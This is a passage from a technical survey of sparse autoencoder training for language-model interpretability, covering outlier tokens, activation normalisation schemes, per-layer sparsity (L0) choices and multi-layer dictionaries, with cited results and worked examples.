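A norm filter drops any token whose norm exceeds some multiple of the median, whatever its position or type. Qwen Scope, a public suite of SAEs for Qwen models, was trained on data with extreme activations removed, but the cut-off wasn't published. Delisle and Tan tried cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median on these SAEs. At the early and middle layers they tested, each cut-off removed about 0.8% of activations. Before filtering, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) outside the first principal component was 92 to 220 times the reported FVU,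 but after filtering the two were nearly equal.

The cut-off mattered more at layer 30. A cut-off of ten times the median norm still removed 0.82% of activations, but one of twenty times removed none and left 75% of the variance on the first principal component. This would be expected if ordinary norms had grown while the outliers' norms stayed about the same. A multiple chosen at an early layer therefore needs checking at later ones, for example with a histogram of the norms.

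Filtering out tokens has the same drawback as excluding them by position, and the set of excluded tokens also depends on the text. A user has to apply the same filter when splicing in the SAE, or the SAE will receive vectors unlike any in its training data.

### Keeping outliers in

Including the outliers avoids this problem, but TopK SAEs don't always represent them well. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs per model that differed only in their random seed. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen2.5 7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents had directions at least partly aligned with the first principal component. Each run used a different set of latents to reconstruct that component. In the five most affected models, 44 to 48 of the 50 latents whose removal most harmed the model's predictions had no close match in another run.

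SAEs with an L1 penalty did not have this problem, as 95% to 100% of their 50 most important latents had a match. Reconstructing the dominant direction from decoder columns that only partly align with it requires larger activations, which an L1 penalty discourages but TopK does not.

For TopK SAEs, Delisle and Tan propose a "bypass". They remove each activation's component along the first principal component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the removed component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. Error outside the first principal component fell by 0.8% to 33.9% in every model they tested. The model still receives the extreme values it needs, though this requires one extra number per token. However, the SAE's latents don't explain any meaningful variation along the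 removed component among ordinary tokens.

For chat models, there is a separate reason to include special tokens. Markers for the start and end of a turn recur throughout a conversation, and the later ones can attend to everything before them. Their vectors, unlike a BOS token's, may therefore carry information about the conversation.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, trained SAEs on instruction-tuned models with a method they call FAST. It puts conversations into the model's own chat format, special tokens included, and runs each conversation through the model separately. They compared it with the usual practice of joining texts together and cutting them into blocks of 2,048 tokens. These are the errors on special tokens for L1 SAEs at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

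| Training data | log₂ of mean squared error | Error relative to FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text in blocks | 5.1985 | 23 |
| Conversation data in blocks | 1.5093 | 1.8 |
| FAST | 0.6468 | 1 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to conversation data, which cut the error by a factor of about 13. FAST's handling of each conversation cut it by another factor of 1.8. FAST also seemed to produce more interpretable latents. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GPT-4o rated 21.1% of FAST's latents as high quality, compared with 7.0% with training on pretraining text and 10.2% with training on conversation data in blocks.

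Li and colleagues also amplified latents associated with special tokens while the model answered 1,010 instructions. Moderate amplification improved the answers, but strong amplification made them repetitive. These latents evidently affect what the model writes, which is a reason to train SAEs that include them.

The study doesn't settle whether to include BOS, because Li and colleagues compared whole training schemes and didn't test FAST with the special tokens removed. They showed that an SAE reconstructs chat markers much better after training on conversations, but they didn't show that including the markers improves the latents for ordinary words. They also trained each SAE on only about 41 million tokens, roughly a hundredth of the smallest amount used for Gemma Scope.

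### Choosing for a given use

For an SAE meant to explain ordinary text, leaving out BOS and padding is a sensible default. It keeps $C$ and the FVU meaningful, even though the gain in reconstruction may be negligible. Models with outliers at later positions, such as Qwen2.5 7B, also need a norm filter or a bypass.

For studying chat behaviour, the evidence favours training on formatted conversations and keeping the formatting markers that follow earlier text. The fixed tokens at the start of the sequence can still be excluded, as in Lieberum and colleagues' SAEs.

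An SAE that has to replace a model's activations at every position must handle the outliers. In Delisle and Tan's tests of TopK SAEs, the bypass gave a prediction loss about equal to or lower than that of ordinary training on all tokens, and far lower than that of training without outliers. The best choice for L1 and JumpReLU SAEs is less clear, because these experiments don't isolate the effect of including BOS on an SAE with a sparsity penalty. Research on attention sinks is an exception to the default because it studies the excluded tokens.

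## Giving every token the same norm

Per-token normalisation divides each activation vector by its own norm, so every token ends up with norm 1 and none can be an outlier in length:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

Per-token normalisation turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into (0.6, 0.8), so an SAE can no longer distinguish them. Per-layer rescaling preserves the ratios between norms within a layer.

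Gao and colleagues used a version that first subtracts the average of the vector's own coordinates, $\bar{x}$, from each coordinate:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}}{\|x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}\|}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. They did this before encoding and before computing reconstruction errors, so their SAEs never had to fit a token's norm. The result is LayerNorm without its learned gains, scaled to norm 1 instead of $\sqrt{n}$. This suits GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the coordinate mean, so in models that use it, subtracting the mean removes information that the sublayers can use.

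### Rescaling each coordinate separately

Some recent work instead standardises each coordinate $j$ with its own mean and standard deviation over many tokens:

$$\tilde{x}_j = \frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) estimated these statistics from 50,000 activations. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) used statistics from its training split.

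Unlike division by a constant or by a token's norm, this changes the angles between vectors. Suppose both coordinates have mean 0, with standard deviations of 10 and 1:

| Rescaling | First vector | Second vector | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 11° |
| One constant, C = 10 | (1, 0.1) | (1, −0.1) | 11° |
| Per token | (0.995, 0.0995) | (0.995, −0.0995) | 11° |
| Per coordinate | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 90° |

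(Gao and colleagues' subtraction of the coordinate mean can also change angles, but the division that follows it doesn't.)

Standardisation makes an error in a low-variance coordinate count as much as a proportionally larger error in a high-variance one. As a side effect, it can also remove outliers in norm. If a coordinate has an extreme value on one token in 1,024 and is close to zero on the rest, that value is about 32 standard deviations from the mean, however large it is. Two such coordinates on the same token together contribute about 45 to its standardised norm. An ordinary token in LLaMA2-13B would have a standardised norm of about 72, so the token with the extreme values would no longer stand out.

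Because the statistics are fixed, one can fold them into the SAE's weights, but the decoder columns then have different lengths. In the example above, the unit column (1, 0) becomes 10 long and (0, 1) stays at length 1, so no single constant converts all activations to raw units. Gerasimov and colleagues solve this by renormalising the columns after folding.

Bogdanov and Huang trained their sparse autoencoders on standardised activations. In their main patching experiments, which swap latent values between languages, they encoded activations at their native scale. This mismatch could affect which latents activate, so they repeated the patching with normalised activations at representative layers. The results for Qwen were stable.

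### How much each token counts in the loss

Let $u = x/\|x\|$ be a token's direction and $\hat{u} = \hat{x}/\|x\|$ its reconstruction in the same units. With one constant for the layer, the token's squared error is

$$\frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{C^2} = \frac{\|x\|^2}{C^2}\,\|u - \hat{u}\|^2$$

Without normalisation, the squared error weights each token's relative squared error by its squared norm. If two vectors have norms 10 and 30 and the SAE's error is 20% of the norm in each case, the squared errors are 4 and 36. With per-token normalisation, the squared error is $\|u - \hat{u}\|^2$, where $u$ is the normalised vector and $\hat{u}$ is its reconstruction, and it equals 0.04 for both.

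For ordinary tokens, the size of this change depends on the model. The norms of last prompt tokens had a coefficient of variation of 8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With one constant, a token one standard deviation above the mean norm would count about 1.4 times as much as one that far below it. In Gemma-2-9B-it, where the coefficient of variation was 53%, it would count about ten times as much.

Per-token normalisation also equalises the sparsity penalty, both within a layer and between layers. With a single normalisation constant, a given λ penalises short vectors more heavily than long ones, for the same reason that it penalises layers with small norms more heavily.

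Fengyuan Hu considered a halfway option in *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, which was to multiply the penalty by each token's own squared norm instead of the layer's squared mean norm. For Hu's SAEs, whose activations stay between 0 and 1, the loss for one token would be

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \|x\|^2 \sum_i c_i = \|x\|^2 \left[\|u - \hat{u}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i c_i\right]$$

The balance inside the brackets no longer depends on the token's norm, but tokens with large norms still dominate the total. Hu suspected that the SAE might overfit to them but did not test this.

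### Does a token's length matter?

The argument for per-token normalisation is that a transformer's sublayers read normalised activations, so they use only the direction of the residual stream. SAE training should therefore weight every direction equally, whatever the length of the vector.

The starting point is correct for pre-norm models, except that the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain after normalising, so equal errors in two directions can have different effects. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) suggest including these gains in the SAE's encoder but leave this for future work.

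They also found that swapping directions between random pairs of tokens changed the model's output distribution 219 times as much as swapping their norms. This is strong evidence that direction matters more than norm, but the ratio probably exaggerates the difference. Most ordinary tokens at a layer have similar norms, so swapping two norms often changes little, whereas swapping directions replaces nearly everything the model has computed at that position.

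Length still affects later layers, because a longer vector keeps more of its direction when a sublayer adds an update. Suppose a sublayer adds an update of length 6 at right angles to the stream. If the stream has norm 20, its direction turns by about 17°. If it has norm 40, the sublayer receives the same normalised input and adds the same update, but the direction turns by only about 9°. This difference in direction changes the input to later sublayers.

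Weighting every token equally is harder to justify if the SAE's output has to replace the model's activations. A 10% error is 2 units on a vector of norm 20 and 40 units on a vector of norm 400. The next sublayer normalises both vectors, so the two errors do similar damage at first. But if later layers add an orthogonal vector of norm 20 to each, the error falls to about 7% of the shorter vector's norm and stays near 10% of the longer one's.

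Cancellation makes this much worse. The first token's vector in LLaMA2-13B has a norm of about 1,486, and late layers remove most of it. A 1% error in that vector is about 15 units. If the late layers reduced the vector to an ordinary norm of 42 but left the error in place, the error would grow to 35%.

### Normalising only the encoder

Naihin and Stambler use a less drastic design. Their SAE ignores some or all of the input's length when it decides which latents to activate, but still reconstructs the raw vector. Latent $i$ gets the score

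$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\|x_c\|^{a}\cos(x_c, w_i) + b_{\mathrm{enc},i}$$

where $x_c$ is the activation minus the decoder bias and $w_i$ is a unit-norm encoder row. With $a = 1$, this is an ordinary encoder up to a constant factor. With $a = 0$, only the direction counts. Training settled on $a \approx 0.26$ when all latents shared one value. When each latent had its own, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. Fixing $a$ at 0 tended to make training collapse, because the decoder then had no good way to recover the vector's length.

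At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the new SAEs and standard ones both explained about 77% of the variance. For each of eight classification datasets, Naihin and Stambler then looked for the single latent that best predicted the labelled concept. Accuracy averaged 66.7% for standard SAEs and 81.3% for those with a separate $a$ for each latent. Standard SAEs did better only on sentiment, by 3.5 points. A language model judged about a fifth of the latents interpretable in both designs, so the advantage comes from which concepts the SAE covers.

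Per-token normalisation gives every token equal weight in the loss and also changes how the encoder chooses latents. To separate these effects, they reweighted the standard SAE's loss so that tokens with small and large norms had equally large gradients. This closed only 1.9% to 6.8% of the accuracy gap, so equal weight in the loss seems to matter much less than how the encoder chooses latents.

Part of the problem comes from BatchTopK, the method they used, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch. Tokens with large norms can therefore leave fewer latents for tokens with small norms. Ordinary TopK selects latents separately for each token, and Simon and colleagues point out that rescaling a token multiplies all its encoder outputs by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. This is exact only without biases. The new design still gained 5 to 7 points with ordinary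 TopK, so some of its advantage probably comes from the unit-norm encoder rows, the biases or the course of training.

The standard SAE also reconstructed long tokens poorly. For the quarter with the largest norms, its reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the inputs. A separately trained reference SAE had a similar problem, so it wasn't limited to one training run, but a baseline that handled these tokens better might have narrowed the gap. The gain on Gemma 2 2B was only 3.4 points, and in three models with LayerNorm, the advantage disappeared at deep layers. Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm passes on some information about length. But LayerNorm gives essentially the same output for $x$ and $10x$, so that information would have to come from directions that happen to correlate with length.

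### Getting back to raw activations

Full per-token normalisation removes the length from both the encoder's input and its target. To return to the model's units, one has to store each token's norm and multiply the reconstruction by it:

$$\hat{x}_{\mathrm{raw}} = \|x\|\,\hat{u}$$

Gao and colleagues' version also needs the coordinate mean. Delisle and Tan count the stored numbers as extra coefficients, so an SAE with 64 active latents uses 65 numbers per token, or 66 with the mean. The latents explain none of the variation in these stored numbers.

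One can't fold a token's norm into the SAE's weights, unlike Lieberum and colleagues' scale constant. Dividing by the norm also changes the kind of function that the SAE computes. A ReLU encoder is piecewise linear: while the same latents stay active, equal steps in the input produce equal steps in each activation. With normalisation, a latent's activation is

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{w_i \cdot x}{\|x\|} + b_i\right)$$

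which curves as $x$ changes. Take a latent with encoder row (1, 0) and no bias:

| Raw activation | Ordinary encoder | With per-token normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 0.60 |
| (6, 4) | 6 | 0.83 |
| (9, 4) | 9 | 0.91 |
| (3, 8) | 3 | 0.35 |

The activation is now a share of the token's norm rather than a length in the model's units, so each extra 3 units of the latent's own feature adds less than the last. In the final row, the amount of the feature is the same as in the first, but the activation is over 40% lower because something unrelated made the vector longer. Anyone splitting a latent's activation into contributions from earlier layers therefore has to hold the norm fixed or account for its changes.

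### Comparisons with raw training

daMS2005, in *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, published a pair of TopK SAEs for layer 15 of that model, both with 163,840 latents and 64 active per token. The final normalised training errors were 0.3033 with raw activations and 0.3045 with layer-normalised ones. At layer 7, the raw SAE again had a slightly lower error (0.2750 compared with 0.2771), despite having a fifth fewer latents.

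These differences are tiny, and they may not mean much, because it's unclear from the model card whether both errors were computed in the same space. The layer-normalised SAEs reverse the normalisation after decoding, so their error could have been computed in either raw or normalised space. The same SAE can score quite differently in the two. For example, if an SAE leaves relative squared errors of 0.1 on a token of norm 10 and 0.3 on a token of norm 30, its overall error is 0.28 in raw space and 0.20 in normalised space (taking the mean activation as zero).

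Delisle and Tan found a large effect of this kind in one of OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. The SAE's FVU outside the first principal component was 1.03 times its total FVU in normalised space and 10.9 times its total FVU in raw space.

They also ran a controlled comparison, undoing all preprocessing before measuring anything. Each SAE had 64 active latents, and results are averaged over three random seeds. All versions subtract the dataset mean first. "Unit norm" then divides by the token's norm, and "layer norm" also subtracts the coordinate mean, as Gao and colleagues do. The last column is the model's prediction loss with the SAE spliced in.

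| Model | Training data | FVU outside first component | Model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Raw | 0.1365 | 4.114 |
| GPT-2 | Unit norm | 0.1380 | 4.129 |
| GPT-2 | Layer norm | 0.1382 | 4.129 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Raw | 0.2214 | 3.196 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Unit norm | 0.2215 | 3.193 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Layer norm | 0.2217 | 3.201 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Raw | 0.1975 | 3.042 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Layer norm | 0.1950 | 3.038 |
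| Qwen2.5 7B | Raw | 0.3233 | 2.505 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Layer norm | 0.4744 | 2.656 |

Measuring error in raw units favours SAEs trained to minimise that error, so the normalised ones should do slightly worse. The model's prediction loss doesn't have this bias, and normalisation barely changed it in three of the four models but clearly worsened it in Qwen2.5 7B. This is possibly because extreme activations pull the dataset mean away from typical tokens, so subtracting the mean gives ordinary tokens a shared offset. A fixed bias can correct this offset in raw activations, but not after each token has been divided by a different norm.

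PCA whitening did better on Qwen2.5 7B. It cut the error outside the first component by 39% and lowered the model's loss to 2.465, although total FVU rose to 2.4 times the raw SAE's. On GPT-2, it slightly increased the model's loss.

One of the main reasons to normalise each token is to make a sparsity penalty equally strong for short and long vectors. The comparison doesn't test this because all of these SAEs use TopK, which has no such penalty. An L1 or JumpReLU SAE might benefit more.

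## Choosing the sparsity level for each layer

Rescaling gives every layer's activations the same typical length, but layers still differ in how many directions they use. One layer's activations may be close to a sum of 20 features, while another's need 200. Anyone who trains an SAE for each layer therefore has to decide what the SAEs should have in common. There are four common rules:

- use one sparsity coefficient λ at every layer
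- tune λ at each layer until the SAE reaches a chosen average L0
- fix the number of active latents directly, with TopK or a target L0
- pick the sparsity at each layer that gives the same reconstruction quality

### The four rules on two example layers

Suppose two layers both have activations of norm 1, made up of features at right angles to each other. At the "compact" layer, the largest feature supplies 10% of the squared norm, and each further feature supplies 10% less than the one before. At the "diffuse" layer, the largest supplies 2%, and each further one supplies 2% less than the one before. An ideal SAE with an L0 penalty keeps only the features whose squared size exceeds λ. The two middle rules share a row here because both fix L0:

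| Held equal | L0, compact | L0, diffuse | Error, compact | Error, diffuse | Smallest stored feature, compact | Smallest stored feature, diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.002 | 38 | 114 | 1.8% | 10% | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| L0 = 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.5% | 36% | 0.024 | 0.086 |
| Error = 10% | 22 | 114 | 10% | 10% | 0.105 | 0.045 |

With **one λ everywhere**, a latent at either layer must reduce the squared error by at least 0.2% of the typical squared norm to offset its penalty. L0 and the error can both differ between layers. This rule introduces the least bias when comparing single magnitudes, because the cut-off is the same fraction of the norm at both layers. With an L1 penalty, the amount of shrinkage is also the same. This advantage doesn't extend to totals, because the diffuse layer has three times as many magnitudes to add up.

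**Tuning λ to reach a chosen L0** equalises the average number of active latents across layers but lets the error and the cut-off vary. A feature of size 0.05 now gets a latent at the compact layer and none at the diffuse one, so someone following it through the model might conclude that it had disappeared. An L1 penalty also shrinks the features that remain. To get 50 active latents, it has to subtract about 0.023 from every feature at the compact layer and 0.086 at the diffuse one. A feature of size 0.1 would be stored as 0.077 at the first and 0.014 at the second.

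**A fixed count** has the same bias in its cut-offs, but TopK avoids the shrinkage. TopK fixes the count at $k$ on every token, not just on average, so its cut-off varies between tokens. A feature can be dropped on one token because $k$ other features were larger there.

Setting sparsity for **equal reconstruction quality** across layers reverses the bias, so weak features are lost in the layers whose activations are easiest to reconstruct. The compact layer reaches 10% error with only 22 latents, so it loses every feature smaller than about 0.105, while the diffuse layer keeps features less than half that size.

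Matching quality across layers requires a choice between matching FVU and matching the model's loss, because SAEs at two layers can have the same FVU but damage the model's predictions by different amounts. Lieberum and colleagues found a similar difference between SAEs on the residual stream and SAEs on sublayer outputs. Their FVU was roughly comparable, but splicing in the residual-stream SAEs did more damage to the model's predictions. They suggest that a large error in one sublayer's output is still small relative to the whole stream.

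### Why a shared λ gives different L0

Early evidence came from Hu's SAEs for GPT-2, where L0 rose with depth and then fell even after Hu scaled the penalty to each layer's norm. Hu conjectured that this happened because activations are more discrete near the model's input and output, but did not test the idea.

L0 alone couldn't confirm it anyway, because a shared λ can give a diffuse layer more or fewer latents than a compact one. In the example above, λ = 0.002 gives the diffuse layer three times as many. With λ = 0.03, the compact layer keeps 12 features and the diffuse layer keeps none, because no single feature there is large enough to outweigh the sparsity penalty.

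SAEs with a fixed capacity give more direct evidence that layers differ, but whether early or late layers are harder to reconstruct varies between studies. *Less is Enough* (2026) reports a consistently higher final loss at layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than at layers 16 and 24, and attributes it to early representations being less compressible. Larger activation norms are an unlikely cause, since norms usually grow with depth. In daMS2005's TopK SAEs for OLMo 3 7B Think with 64 active latents, the normalised error instead rises from 0.275 at layer 7 to 0.344 at layer 23, even though the layer 7 SAE is narrower. There seems to be no general rule about whether deeper layers need more or fewer latents.

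Differences between layers may be gradual. Lieberum and colleagues plotted reconstruction quality against L0 for roughly evenly spaced layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and found that performance varied smoothly through both models. If other models behave the same way, one could tune λ at a few depths and interpolate for the layers in between.

### Reaching a target L0

An ordinary sparsity penalty doesn't control L0 directly, so tuning λ means training several SAEs and measuring the L0 of each. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) covers six values of L0, from 50 to 820. The researchers set $k$ to each value for TopK SAEs, but for standard L1 SAEs they had to search a grid of penalties from 0.012 to 0.06 to span a similar range.

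Lieberum and colleagues made their λ sweeps practical by saving Gemma 2's activations to disk, so they could retrain with a different λ without running the language model again. The activations took up about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens at a single site of the 9B model. Users can choose among several released SAEs per site, but the available L0 values may not match exactly between layers.

For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues built the target into the loss. Writing $N$ for the number of active latents and $L_0^*$ for the target, they print the penalty as

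$$\lambda\, \frac{2}{L_0^*}\, (N - L_0^*)^2$$

An ordinary L0 penalty always pushes the count down. This one pushes it towards the target from either side. They explain that the factor in front makes the gradient roughly match that of the ordinary penalty when the SAE uses twice as many latents as intended. The printed factor doesn't do this:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial N}\left[\lambda\, \frac{2}{L_0^*}\,(N - L_0^*)^2\right] = \frac{4\lambda\,(N - L_0^*)}{L_0^*}$$

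At $N = 2L_0^*$ this equals 4λ, whereas the ordinary penalty's gradient is λ. A factor of $1/(2L_0^*)$ would give λ, so the 2 probably belongs in the denominator. Copying λ from one version of the formula to the other changes the gradient by a factor of four.

The mistake, if it is one, has little effect on the final L0. Let $s$ be the squared error that one more latent would save. With the corrected factor, training settles where this saving equals the gradient of the penalty, which gives

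$$N = L_0^*\left(1 + \frac{s}{\lambda}\right)$$

The SAE overshoots its target by a fraction $s/\lambda$, so λ determines only the size of the overshoot. In the two-layer example with a target of 50, λ = 0.02 would give about 51 latents at the compact layer and 64 at the diffuse one, while λ = 0.2 would give 50 and 52. A single λ can therefore work for every layer if it is large enough. In effect, the quadratic penalty automatically adjusts the penalty for each additional latent at each layer, so it has the same bias as any other rule that fixes L0.

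(The formula as written applies to one token's count. If the training code does the same, the penalty also discourages tokens from using different numbers of latents, and the SAE behaves more like TopK.)

McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with targets of 10 and 100 at every layer, and of 10, 50 and 150 at four depths in each model. Equal targets make the counts comparable across layers, but the errors can still be very unequal. A target of 10 would leave 35% of the squared norm unexplained at the compact layer and 82% at the diffuse one.

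They also added a penalty on latents that activate too often, and an aggressive version removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. A concept that is common at one layer and rare at another could therefore have its own latent only at the layer where it is rare.

### Whether L0 has a correct value

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 should not be set arbitrarily. They say that if the true features are correlated, an SAE with too few active latents mixes them together, and one with too many learns other mixtures.

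Their proof includes an example with two features, each of size 1 when present, and an SAE that can use only one latent per input. Feature 1 appears alone on 40% of inputs, both features appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. A latent that points along feature 1 misses feature 2 whenever both are present, so its mean squared error is 0.4. A latent that points along (0.6, 0.4) has a mean squared error of 0.15. Training on reconstruction error would therefore favour the latent that mixes the two features.

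The mixture also distorts the latent's magnitude, which is 0.83 when feature 1 is alone and 1.39 when both features are present, although feature 1 has size 1 in both cases. If L0 were too low at one layer and correct at the next, the magnitude of a concept's latent could change between them because the latent at the second layer no longer included a related concept.

They trained SAEs on synthetic data to test whether this happens. In the smaller experiment, five features each appeared on 40% of inputs, so each input had two on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. Another SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started at the correct solution, but training moved it away. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four each gained a positive component of it. When the correlation was negative, they gained a negative component. With no correlation,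 the latents did not mix features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove, for a simplified SAE without biases, that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error when some inputs contain more features than the SAE can use. But in the proof, it is always positive mixing that reduces the error, so the proof doesn't explain the negative components in the experiment.

The larger experiment had 50 features, with 11 present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned them all correctly. Many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, but every latent was affected at an L0 of 5. The SAE trained at 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. On a plot of error against L0, the incorrect dictionary would therefore look better than the correct one. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a companion post,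 concludes that there is fundamentally no tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction.

SAEs whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training learned the correct features, but those whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 never fully recovered. This supports the usual practice of raising λ gradually from zero, as in both Gemma Scope releases, because L0 then tends to approach its final value from above.

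### Estimating the correct L0 in language models

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder columns:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

Here $M$ is the number of latents. If many latents absorb the same extra feature, their columns point in more similar directions and $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ rises. Because $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ depends only on directions, rescaling the activations by a constant doesn't affect it. On the synthetic data with 50 features, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0.

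They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two language models at a range of L0 values. As a separate check, they measured sparse probing, in which a classifier has to recognise a concept from only a few latents, on more than 100 tasks. These are the values that $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ pointed to:

| Model and layer | SAE type | L0 suggested by $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | BatchTopK | about 200 |
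| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | about 200 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | about 250–300 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | BatchTopK | about 200 |

For layer 5 and the Llama model, the L0 value is at the "elbow", the point just before $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ jumps at low L0. For layer 12, it is where $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ reaches its minimum. Probing performance peaked near the elbow in each case. Most of the public SAEs checked for comparison had an L0 below 100.

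In the table, layers 5 and 12 of Gemma 2 2B have about the same correct L0, so there is no evidence there that it varies by layer. This isn't enough to conclude that it is constant, because the paper tested only a few layers and the curve for layer 5 was nearly flat over a wide range. A sweep at every layer would have taken too much compute. The paper recommends using $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ mainly to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low.

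The correct L0 also depends on the SAE's width. With only 25 latents for the 50 synthetic features, it fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features were present on average. By the same logic, two layers with different numbers of common features could need different L0 values at the same width.

A language model may not have one correct L0 even at a single layer. The synthetic features were either present or absent, so the correct L0 was well defined. If real features fade out gradually, as in the compact and diffuse layers, any count depends on the cutoff chosen. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK at high L0, possibly because each latent has its own threshold.

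JumpReLU may also strengthen the case for a shared λ. On the synthetic data, JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's method had an L0 close to the true 11 across a wide range of λ values. If this happened in language models, each layer would end up near its own correct L0 without separate tuning. The effect requires a clear gap between the features worth keeping and everything else, and it's uncertain whether real layers have one.

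### The case for treating L0 as a free choice

Much SAE research treats L0 as a setting that users can choose to suit their purpose. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) takes this furthest by training a single SAE whose L0 users can choose afterward. At L0 values up to 128, it reconstructed activations at least as well as SAEs trained for one particular L0. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that reconstruction error can reward wrong features. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder* also describes L0 values from 128 to 512 as rarely used in practice, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's L0 estimates for Gemma and Llama fall in that range.

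Results on other measures are mixed. *Less is Enough* found that performance on its downstream task stayed stable as $k$ went from 10 to 40, but those values are too far below 200 to show whether a much larger $k$ would have helped. McDougall and colleagues found that a higher L0 improved reconstruction in Gemma 3 1B without much effect on how interpretable the latents were. This is better evidence that L0 can be chosen freely, at least up to 150, their highest target. But their interpretability test measures whether a description predicts when a latent activates, and a latent could pass even if its decoder direction contained a little of several other features.

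Reconstruction error is of little help in choosing $k$ for the OLMo SAEs. At layer 23, doubling $k$ from 64 to 128 lowered the error from 0.344 to 0.330, or about 4%. If every further doubling also removed 4%, matching layer 15's error of 0.303 would take about 500 active latents. daMS2005 recommends 64 latents at layers 7 and 15 and 128 at layers 23 and 31, which narrows the gap in error without closing it. Someone comparing magnitudes between layers 15 and 23 might prefer the SAEs with $k$ = 64 at both layers, but using the same $k$ wouldn't give the two SAEs the same cut-off. Finding out whether the extra 64 latents make the features at layer 23 more accurate would take a separate measure, such as probing.

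For comparing magnitudes, a shared λ on rescaled activations is the best default, provided that L0 isn't too low at any layer. Checking this requires training SAEs at several sparsity levels. Eight levels at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would take 208 SAEs, so it is usually practical to check only a few depths. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, but their method needed a lot of tuning on language models. Setting L0 too high is safer than setting it too low, especially with JumpReLU.

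## Training one dictionary on several layers

Researchers can set sparsity layer by layer because each SAE has its own loss. Some instead train a single dictionary on several layers to follow a feature through the model without matching latents between SAEs. The layers then usually share one loss, and differences in norm determine how much each layer contributes to it.

If $e_l$ is the squared error at layer $l$ as a fraction of the squared norm, the shared reconstruction loss is

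$$\sum_l \|x_l - \hat{x}_l\|^2 = \sum_l \|x_l\|^2\, e_l$$

In GPT2-XL, the residual norm at layer 41 is 4.9 times that at layer 5, so the same relative error adds about 24 times as much to a squared-error loss. Lowering the relative error at layer 41 by one percentage point reduces the loss as much as lowering it by about 24 points at layer 5.

Tuning λ can't correct this, because λ weights the sparsity penalty against the total error, not one layer against another. TopK doesn't help either, although it makes an SAE for one layer largely insensitive to the length of its inputs. Training would still use most of the dictionary for the layers with the longest vectors.

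### One SAE for every layer

Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer SAE has the same architecture as an ordinary TopK SAE. It is trained on the residual vectors from every layer, each as a separate example, so a token in a 24-layer model supplies 24 examples. Each latent has one decoder direction for the whole model, but its activation can differ from layer to layer.

Lawson and colleagues handle scale in two places. They standardise each activation vector to zero mean and unit variance before the encoder, and rescale the decoder's output afterwards. They also train on the FVU instead of the plain squared error, because the plain error would favour the layers with the greatest magnitudes. (The description suggests that each vector is standardised with its own mean and variance, as in the SAEs of Gao and colleagues, whose code they built on.)

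The auxiliary loss for dead latents, which had a weight of 1/32, still depended on the scale of the inputs because it used the plain squared error. In Pythia-70M, when the number of dead latents rose, the auxiliary loss fell and the FVU at the last layer got worse. Lawson and colleagues attribute this to the larger scale of the last layer's inputs. Normalising the auxiliary loss for each token, as Gao and colleagues did, would avoid the problem.

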